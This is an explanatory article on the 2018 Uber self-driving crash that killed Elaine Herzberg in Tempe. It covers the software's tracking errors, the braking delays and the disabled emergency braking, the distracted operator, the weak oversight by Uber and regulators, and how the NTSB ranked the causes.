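# How the 2018 Uber self-driving death in Tempe changed safety testing and public oversight

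## Self-driving tests on public roads before the crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving sport utility vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber was testing the vehicle. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the computer failed, but she did not take over until an instant before the impact. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

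Uber stopped all its self-driving road tests the day after the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took twenty months to complete its report. People still disagree about what the death changed. Some say it reformed how the industry tests its cars, while others say governments went on checking the industry about as little as before. Judging either claim requires knowing what companies were doing on public roads in March 2018 and what anyone required of them.

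### The technology under test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. Uber's ADS used a lidar on the roof (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software classified each detected object as, for example, a vehicle or pedestrian, predicted the object's path, and adjusted the car's speed and steering to avoid a conflict. Driver-assistance features on ordinary cars, such as lane-keeping, do much less, and the human remains the driver throughout. The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), says that brand names like Tesla's Autopilot, which is driver assistance, add to public confusion about the difference.

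SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives or constantly supervises. At Level 3, the system drives and monitors the road, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human backup under limited conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

Uber was aiming for Level 4, but a level describes what the designers intend. In March 2018 the system was still unfinished and everyone involved expected it to make mistakes, so in practice a human had to supervise it constantly, much as with a Level 2 car.

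Engineers call the roads and conditions for which they build a system its operational design domain. Uber limited its Tempe tests to urban and rural routes that it had already mapped in detail, excluding highways. The cars could drive themselves at up to 45 mph in any weather except heavy rain or snow. Uber set no limit on testing in the dark. The software prevented anyone from turning on the ADS away from a mapped route, but the person in the car was responsible for following the weather limits.

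### Why the tests took place in traffic

Uber used its Tempe centre to test its automated driving system (ADS) and collect data for improving it. Public roads produce situations that engineers would not think to stage, or would not stage often enough. For example, Uber's test staff told NTSB investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the computer was driving. But testing on public roads also means that people who have not agreed to take part share the road with a system its makers know is incomplete.

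Companies across the industry dealt with this by using an operator, often called a "safety driver", who was paid to sit in the test vehicle, watch the road and take over if the ADS failed. Uber's operators had to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and also log unusual events on a tablet computer. The safety of a test drive therefore depended on the operator at least as much as on the software. A fairly good ADS with a poor safeguard may be more dangerous than an unfinished one with a reliable safeguard.

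Verification, in the broad sense, is all the work of producing evidence that a system is safe enough for its use, and some of that evidence can be gathered without driving on public roads. A team that has rewritten its braking software might run it through thousands of recorded street scenes in simulation, then send a dummy across a closed track in front of the car, then pay outside auditors to review the results. Each company decided how much of this should come before the first drive in traffic. The NTSB later objected to this approach, telling the US Department of Transportation in December 2018 that road testing "cannot serve to demonstrate safety" and that developers need to define what safe means before they start.

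A safety case organizes such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Suppose a company wants to test on a two-mile loop at 25 mph in daylight. Its safety case might argue that the sensors detect a pedestrian at 80 metres, that the car can stop in well under that distance, and that a second safeguard covers sensor failures, with test results supporting each claim. A critic can then look for the weakest claim. UL 4600, the first standard built around safety cases for self-driving cars, was still awaiting approval when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019. The standard was intended more for finished vehicles than for test vehicles.

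A safety management system (SMS) concerns the organisation rather than the car. Such systems are well established in aviation and have four parts, which are safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. For example, to keep operators from looking at their phones, a company bans phones (policy), works out what would happen if someone broke the ban and adds a safeguard (risk management), reviews camera footage to check whether operators obey (assurance), and trains staff to take the matter seriously and report lapses (promotion). If the company only banned phones, it would have no way to know whether the ban worked.

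### Who oversaw what

Under American law, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, investigates defects and orders recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own products comply, and NHTSA tests a selection afterwards rather than approving cars in advance. The states issue licences, register vehicles, and make and enforce traffic law.

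The NTSB is not part of this division because it is not a regulator. It investigates accidents, states a probable cause, and recommends changes that the recipients may ignore. Its probable cause is not a finding of legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

Test cars like Uber's fell into a gap between NHTSA's oversight and the states'. Uber started with a 2017 Volvo XC90, which met every applicable federal standard. The car still met them after Uber added sensors and computers and switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, a factory-fitted system that brakes by itself to avoid or soften a collision, because no federal standard required such a system. A vehicle built without a steering wheel would typically have needed an NHTSA exemption to use public roads. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary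 of its work on automated vehicles, a converted ordinary car typically needs none. Federal officials therefore had no occasion to review Uber's ADS before the company tested it on public roads.

To Arizona officials, the test vehicle was a registered car with a licensed driver. The Volvo was light enough that the driver needed no commercial licence, and the state required no mechanical inspection. Most of the time, though, the computer steered and braked while the driver supervised, and the NTSB observed that it might not be obvious at a given moment which of them was in control. Nobody in either government was responsible for checking whether the driver could catch the software's errors hour after hour.

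NHTSA's authority over safety defects covered new technology, even where no standard existed. But the agency had to find a defect before it could use that authority, and companies did not have to tell it what was in their test cars.

### The federal guidance of 2016 and 2017

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) said that, as equipment took over driving, the agency's work would come to include something like licensing a non-human driver. NHTSA planned to ask each company for a safety assessment letter covering 15 areas at least four months before the company began road tests of a new automated feature. For each area, a company official would sign beside one of three statements: the system met the guidance, it did not, or the area did not apply. The letters would be voluntary at first, but NHTSA listed a rule to make them mandatory among its next steps.

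The 2016 policy also included a model for state law. Under this model, a developer would apply to a state agency before testing, identify every operator, summarise the operators' training, file a safety plan and show that it could pay at least $5 million in damages. The state could bar test cars from places such as school zones.

None of this was binding, and the letters could not begin until NHTSA had completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act. In September 2017, under a new transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced the policy. It reduced the 15 areas to 12 "safety elements", dropping privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. The 12 were: system safety, operational design domain, detection of and response to objects and events, fallback when something fails, validation methods, the interface between human and machine, cybersecurity,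 crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education, and compliance with traffic and other laws.

The letter became the voluntary safety self-assessment, a report in which a developer describes its own safety measures. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* uses crashworthiness as its example, an element on which a company might write a page explaining how the vehicle would protect its occupants. For each element, the company could state that it had considered the matter or that it did not apply. NHTSA had removed the 2016 option of admitting that a system fell short. Companies did not have to publish an assessment, either before testing or at all, and NHTSA would not approve or reject what they wrote. The agency described the guidance as having "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". It encouraged companies to consider whether it would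 be "reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the operator's attention, which turned out to matter most in Tempe.

NHTSA also retreated on the states' role. The application procedure remained only as a list of things that states "could request". The agency said it did not expect states to need new processes and urged them not to turn the guidance into law. It reasoned that conflicting state rules would hold back a technology that might prevent many deaths (35,092 people died on American roads in 2015), and that there was not yet an agreed way to measure a developer's methods. Both concerns were real, but NHTSA was asking the states to leave the design and performance of automated driving systems to it even though it had set no standard for either.

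### Arizona's executive orders

States could add their own requirements, and California already required a permit, but Arizona competed by requiring less. On 25 August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09, which directed state agencies to "undertake any steps necessary" to support self-driving tests. The advocacy group Securing America's Future Energy quoted that phrase when it praised the state's work with Uber. The order also set up an oversight committee, but according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, its role was to advise the state transport department and help the technology advance.

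Accounts differ on what the order required of companies. The law firm Snell & Wilmer listed four basic requirements, including accident insurance and a licensed driver in the car, though the text it quoted applies those rules to "such pilot programs". The NTSB read the order as allowing tests with or without a person in the car, as long as someone, in the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. Neither account includes a requirement that companies apply for permission. The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised this in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), which cited "no special permits or licensing required" as part of what made Arizona ideal for Uber.

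Ducey signed a second order, 2018-04, on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash. Local media presented it as a tightening of the rules. The Arizona Daily Star reported new safety requirements, chiefly that a car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" when something goes wrong, for example by pulling over and shutting down. KJZZ's *Gov. Ducey Sets New Rules Of The Road For Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reported that companies would also have to comply with standards NHTSA adopted in 2017, although NHTSA had issued only voluntary guidance for these systems that year.

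The new rules required paperwork only from companies testing cars with nobody aboard. Such a company had to send the transport department a written statement that its cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the department had no process for checking whether it was true. Uber filed no statement because it always had an operator aboard, and companies that kept a person in the car had only to obey the laws that already applied to everyone.

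Under the exemption, the state treated the mere presence of an operator as a sufficient safeguard and asked nothing about the operator's training, workload or attention, though there is some sense in worrying more about an empty car. In *The Wild, Wild West*, a post-crash law review study of the state's policy, DeArman called the state's attitude "laissez-faire" and argued for a task force with real power to regulate.

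### Uber and its rivals in Arizona

Arizona's welcome attracted self-driving car companies. Ducey's chief of staff recalled that only one or two had been operating there on a large scale in 2015. By March 2018, about 600 self-driving cars were on the state's roads, according to a figure from the new order reported in Rose Law Group Reporter's *Self-driving cars allowed on Arizona roads without human behind the wheel* (2018). General Motors, Intel, and Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, were all testing there. Waymo already ran some cars with nobody at the wheel, and Smart Cities Dive reported that it obtained a state permit in early 2018 to operate a ride service. That put it in direct competition with Uber, which matched passengers with human drivers and stood to lose a great deal if a rival could operate without drivers.

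Uber set up its self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in 2015. By the time of the crash, ATG employed more than 1,000 people in five locations, with headquarters in Pittsburgh. The Tempe centre had 40 of the converted Volvos, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. In November 2017 ATG stopped carrying passengers in its test cars to concentrate on development. That autumn it also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road.

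## The crash and the decisions behind it

On the evening of the crash, the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in one of Uber's converted Volvos, on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop through Tempe. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when, just before 10 p.m., it came out from under a highway overpass onto a straight stretch of North Mill Avenue. It was in the right-hand lane, travelling at close to the 45 mph limit. The road was dry and most of the street lights were working.

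Elaine Herzberg had stepped off the central median and was pushing her bicycle towards the far kerb, from the car's left to its right. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to it, but a brick pattern across the median looked like a footpath leading to the spot where she crossed. The NTSB thought the level of methamphetamine in her blood had possibly impaired her perception and judgement. None of this explains why the car, which had many sensors and a person paid to watch the road, barely reacted before hitting her.

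### The last 5.6 seconds

NTSB investigators built a timeline from the car's log of what its software detected and did. The software labeled unknown objects "other."

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
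| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

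Radar detected Herzberg first, when the car was about 350 feet away and she was about 10 feet out from the median. The lidar, which had a range of a little over 100 metres, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system tracked her from then until the impact, and the car recorded no sensor faults, but the software mispredicted where she was going.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation, the software predicted an object's movement using a typical goal for that kind of object and its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. For instance, the software expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along it. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's history. Objects labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated them as standing still.

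The software kept changing Herzberg's label, and each time it discarded the history of her positions. After most changes it treated her as a new object that was not moving. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel up the left-hand lane, parallel to the Volvo, as a car or a cyclist might. Neither prediction put her in the Volvo's path. She was walking across the road, and her earlier positions would have shown that whatever her label was. The wrong labels might not have mattered much if the software had kept that history.

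The software also did not assume that people cross the road between junctions, and it gave no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still predict a mid-block crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. When the NTSB opened its files in November 2019, Beene and Levin (2019) reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, which is nearly right. The NTSB attributed the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk, but it also described identifying objects as a challenge for any automated driving system. It is therefore unclear how much the location affected her label, as opposed to her predicted path.

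Uber knew that people might cross the road away from a crosswalk, but it left this hazard out of its software's assumptions. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course so that new operators could practise scanning for jaywalkers.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown, stationary object, now partly in the Volvo's lane, and planned to steer around her on the right, but she was walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

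### The second without braking

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take unusually hard braking. This meant either a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object) or a jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, of more than 5 metres per second cubed.

In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression, while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the NTSB it added the delay because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The worry was reasonable for unfinished software, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Uber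 had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the record does not show how many of those followed unexpected braking.

The software's behavior after the one-second delay is harder to defend. If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, the software braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. A human driver who sees that there is no room to stop will brake anyway, because the speed of the impact greatly affects how badly the person outside the car is hurt.

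Action suppression ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown, but the log does not show whether the slowdown started before Vasquez took the wheel. She began steering left 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had lost a few miles per hour before the impact only because it was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction.

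### What braking could still have achieved

The NTSB's timeline contains enough information to estimate how much the delay cost. The figures below are the author's arithmetic, not the NTSB's.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). Based on its logged speeds from then on, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping within that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, or 0.85 g (the speed squared divided by twice the distance). The software capped braking at 0.71 g, but Tempe police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g on that road, so it could have narrowly stopped in time if the software had allowed harder braking.

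If the software had started braking at once, without the one-second delay, the result would have depended heavily on how quickly the braking could build up.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 0.71 g, building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's actual limits) | 35 mph |
| Up to 0.71 g, building at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 0.71 g instantly | 17.5 mph |
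| 0.92 g instantly | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

Uber limited jerk, the rate at which braking could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, but the car would have reached Herzberg in about 1.23 seconds. By then, its speed would have fallen by half the jerk times the time squared, from 19.3 to about 15.5 metres per second (35 mph). With the limit at 20, braking would reach its cap in 0.35 seconds and stay there for most of the distance.

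These figures involve several simplifications. They assume no braking at the start of each case, but the car was already slowing at roughly 0.1 g for its turn. Including that lowers the 35 mph figure to about 31 mph. The last two rows of the table are ideal cases, because brakes cannot act instantly. Even at 0.92 g, braking that built up at 20 metres per second cubed would have left an impact speed of about 16 mph. On the other hand, the calculations treat Herzberg as standing still. A slower car would have arrived later, by about 0.4 seconds in the 17.5 mph case, and she would have walked about two feet further. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, so she was already past its centre line, and in some of these cases the car might have struck her only a glancing blow.

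Removing action suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed by only 4 to 8 mph. The limits on braking mattered more, and the failure to predict Herzberg's path mattered most. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had just labelled her a bicycle and predicted that she would ride up the next lane. The car was still about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 within Uber's own braking limits. A correct prediction at that moment would have prevented the emergency that triggered action suppression.

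### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision-avoidance system, City Safety, could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. Volvo had enabled Uber to set up its test cars so that City Safety switched off whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe, running 20 variations of the crash with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. In the simulation, the system detected Herzberg at 50 metres, sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began automatic emergency braking (AEB) 1.4 seconds before impact.

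The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, even though the simulated driver did nothing. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Sometimes slowing down was enough to avoid her, because it gave her time to walk out of the way.

Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Real radar and cameras at night might have taken longer to recognise a person behind a bicycle. City Safety's braking for pedestrians and cyclists also worked only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have started.

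However, two outside tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed track, and the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment could avoid an adult crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

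Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons for not running City Safety and the ADS together. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems tried to brake. Uber and Volvo fixed both problems before testing resumed that December. Until then, the test car was in some respects worse at avoiding a collision than the unmodified car. It could brake only up to 0.71 g, and only when that would prevent the collision altogether.

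### What the operator was doing

Vasquez, 44, had worked as a test operator since June 2017. She had completed Uber's three-week training programme and had since travelled this loop 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* puts her total experience supervising the ADS at 152 hours.

A camera facing into the car recorded the operator throughout the trip. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads before the crash, she spent 34% of the time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It happened on her first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue as the crash. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The final one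 began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds, almost the whole time the sensors were tracking Herzberg.

The video does not show what Vasquez was looking at because the bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, but it does show her putting a phone there before she set off. Records from the streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme for the entire trip. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018), Tempe police identified the programme in their report as a talent show on Hulu and concluded that the crash would not have happened if she had not been distracted. Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and was using Uber's logging tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had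 not touched it for 19 minutes.

A driver who was watching the road might have been able to stop. Herzberg becomes visible in the video from the front of the car only about 2 seconds before the impact, but the camera made the road look much darker than it was. Four nights later, under the same lighting, a police officer drove the Volvo towards a colleague who stood at the edge of the road in dark clothes with a bicycle, and saw the colleague from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so that distance overstates how far away a driver would have seen Herzberg. NTSB investigators also found that nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg from the moment the car first detected her.

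The NTSB allowed for the bend before the crash site, since drivers on a curve tend to look along their own lane. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from the crash site, just as Herzberg entered the lane to its left. An attentive driver who noticed her then would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully, and one who noticed her when the radar detected her would have had 3.5 seconds. The NTSB rounded this to between 2 and 4 seconds.

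If anything, that is an underestimate. The NTSB's figures roughly equal the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. By the braking arithmetic above, full braking could have begun as late as about 1.2 seconds before impact if the brakes acted instantly. Allowing for a short delay in real brakes, a driver coming out of the curve had perhaps 2.5 seconds to react, but Vasquez did not look up until about 1 second before impact.

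### Automation complacency

The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, usually because the system rarely fails. Its report drew on several decades of research. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found the effect in 1993 in people who monitored simulated industrial systems, and Metzger and Parasuraman found it in air traffic controllers in 2001. Other researchers identified it in aviation crashes. The NTSB also counted the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket as a case.

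The research also helps predict when complacency will be worse. People are less complacent about simple tasks, and they are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. An operator who has to grab the wheel every few minutes has good reason to keep watching, but after a month without a failure, the same person has much less reason and will be slower to notice the next one. A developer should therefore expect its operators to get worse at catching failures as its software improves, unless it does something to keep them alert.

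Uber had some warning that its operators might stop paying attention. In 2017 the NTSB found that the driver in a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, had relied too heavily on a Level 2 driver-assistance system. It recommended that six manufacturers of cars with such systems find better ways to sense whether the driver was paying attention. Uber's operators had to supervise their cars in a similar way for a whole shift at a time.

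Complacency may not fully explain what Vasquez did. The software she was supervising may not have been very reliable. Smart Cities Dive reported an internal complaint that Uber's operators had to take control every one to three miles. Her own trip had been smoother, with no takeover in the 19 minutes before the crash, and an operator who had completed the same loop 73 times might well have stopped expecting trouble on it. But she put her phone in the console before she left the garage, and studies of people whose attention slips while they monitor a system do not obviously apply to someone who has a television programme playing before the drive begins. The NTSB called her 26.5-second glance deliberate, though its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed it in a separate statement to the 73 uneventful trips.

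The two explanations may be compatible. Vasquez broke a rule she knew about, and her experience with the car had led her to believe that breaking it was safe. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. A company designing a test programme, though, needs a way to detect when an operator stops watching the road, whether her attention drifts or she decides to look elsewhere.

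### One operator and few checks

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had a second person in each test car. This co-pilot sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, noted anything unusual the car did, called out road signs and kept in touch with the base. Vasquez started in this role. Uber then installed a tablet on which the driver could record an event with one or two taps, and decided that a single operator could do both jobs. Uber moved Vasquez to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

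The tablet made logging easier, but the person using it was now the only one watching the road and had to look away to use the screen. The NTSB pointed out that the second operator had also been an extra pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of her duties. Vasquez probably would not have streamed a television programme for 40 minutes with a colleague working on a laptop beside her. Beene and Levin noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators, so having only one was not standard across the industry.

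Cameras could have made up for some of this. Uber had one pointed at every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. The company could not tell investigators how often it had checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a test vehicle. With so few checks, the true number of offenders was probably higher.

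Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash, so nobody can say whether she had also looked away from the road on earlier trips. Her record was clean, and she received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a supervisor could judge without knowing whether she watched the road.

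Uber covered its phone ban in the operator's first weeks of training, and posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe said that phones were not allowed in the left seat. The NTSB criticised Uber for documenting the policy within a larger booklet that operators signed for as a whole. A separate signature might have emphasised the rule, but the lack of checks seems a much bigger problem, because an operator who broke the rule ran little risk of being caught.

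### Nobody in charge of operational safety

The NTSB recorded that ATG, Uber's self-driving division, had a technical team for system safety. But ATG had no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did the safety manager's job, so the same executive was responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe to run.

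Instead of a formal safety plan, ATG had Uber's company-wide values, one of which was "We do the right thing. Period." When these findings came out, Beene and Levin reported, Uber replied that it had had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal safety plan. It did have written rules on seat belts, driving hours, phones and drug tests, but ATG did not apply them consistently. Its policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after any crash, but Vasquez never took one. Her supervisor reached the scene soon after the crash and did not ask for one. A police expert who examined her that night saw no sign that she was impaired, so the missing test probably doesn't help explain the crash, but it does suggest that Uber's staff did not reliably follow its written rules.

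It mattered that nobody had overall responsibility, because most of the decisions behind the crash made sense individually. Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking because the radars interfered with each other. It delayed its own software's emergency braking because of false alarms, and it removed the co-pilot because the tablet had simplified the work. Each change removed a safeguard and made the test car more dependent on the operator. An engineer working on false alarms could reasonably assume that an alert operator would handle real emergencies, while a manager planning shifts could assume that the software and the Volvo's own systems would catch what a lone operator missed. Someone needed to consider what would happen if the operator looked away for five seconds, but nobody at ATG had that as a full-time job.

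### The warning email

At least one manager had objected. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller of ATG's testing-operations group sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the division, Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information broke the story that December and published the email in full. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information's reporters had checked the claims with current and former employees. Uber did not deny that the email existed, and said its safety review after the crash had included the information in the email.

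Miller wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of mistakes by the operator or the technology. A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He said that several operators did not seem properly vetted or trained, and that Uber rarely dismissed people for repeated infractions. Fortune (2018) quoted his complaint that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". He also listed incidents that he said Uber had been slow to investigate, including one in which a car mounted the pavement and drove along it.

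These claims are hard to reconcile with the records Uber gave the NTSB, which list 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, or about two a month. The test car hit something in only two of them. Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone. The two counts may measure different things, since the NTSB's list covers only cars in self-driving mode, while Miller was apparently also counting damage that operators caused, perhaps while driving manually. Minor scrapes may also never have reached the official list. Without the underlying reports, it is impossible to tell which count better reflects how the cars were performing.

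Miller's account of the operators fits better with what investigators later found. Half of those Uber caught using phones had kept their jobs, and Uber had made few checks on the rest. The published excerpts do not mention jaywalkers, action suppression or the disabled Volvo system, so the email was not a prediction of this particular crash. But the head of ATG had received a written warning about poorly trained and poorly disciplined operators when each of them was working alone. Five days was too short to retrain 254 people or rewrite the software, but Uber could have stopped the cars while it looked into the complaint. It kept them on the road until the day after Herzberg died.

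## Who was held responsible: the operator, Uber or the state

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, is the only person a court has punished over Elaine Herzberg's death. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, and prosecutors did not charge the company or any Arizona or federal official. Whether that was fair depends on how much blame an operator should bear for a mistake that her employer made likely and no regulator had tried to prevent.

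### Three accounts of the failure

Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road, and she did not. A former Uber operator from Tempe blamed her in *Former Uber Backup Driver* (2018), calling monitoring the car "her one job". He said the ban on phones in the left seat was among the company's biggest rules, and Uber had dismissed him for breaking it. People who hold this view can also fault Uber. Whatever her supervisors had neglected, Vasquez knew that a two-ton car was travelling at 45 mph and that nobody else in it was watching the road.

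Others trace her behaviour back to the company. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, opened the Board's meeting on the crash by calling the failings of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", which was Uber's ineffective safety culture. The legal scholar Helen Stamp went further, arguing in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024) that Uber itself was guilty of negligent homicide. On this view, Uber gave a lone employee a task that people do badly, switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and then rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown how the arrangement was working.

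Some critics blame the governments that allowed all of this. Jennifer Homendy, another member of the Board, said of NHTSA that "they've put technology advancement here before saving lives", according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* (2019). Phoenix New Times asked how culpable Arizona Governor Doug Ducey was. He had welcomed Uber's cars in December 2016 with "open arms and wide open roads" and mocked California for its regulations.

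### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The operator, Uber and the state all failed, so the argument is about how to rank their failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its three-tier statement of probable cause without amendment on 19 November 2019, with three of its five members sitting, according to Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019).

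| Tier | Who | What the NTSB found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable cause | The operator | She failed to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip |
| Contributing | Uber ATG | Inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of dealing with their automation complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture |
| Further contributing | Herzberg | She crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired |
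| Further contributing | Arizona Department of Transportation | Insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing |

The statement does not mention NHTSA, although the Board criticised the agency at the same meeting. It refers to the software's errors only indirectly, as risks that Uber failed to assess.

Although the Board named the operator first in its ranking, it addressed its six recommendations to others: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to Uber and one to the association that represents state motor vehicle departments. It did not recommend that operators pay more attention.

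### Whether the operator belonged first

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who has testified in court as an expert witness, agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its ranking of the causes. The Board wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring an automated system for failures. It called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency and found that Uber's safety culture contributed specifically to that distraction. Green argues that if the company created the conditions and the behaviour was a normal response to them, the company should come first.

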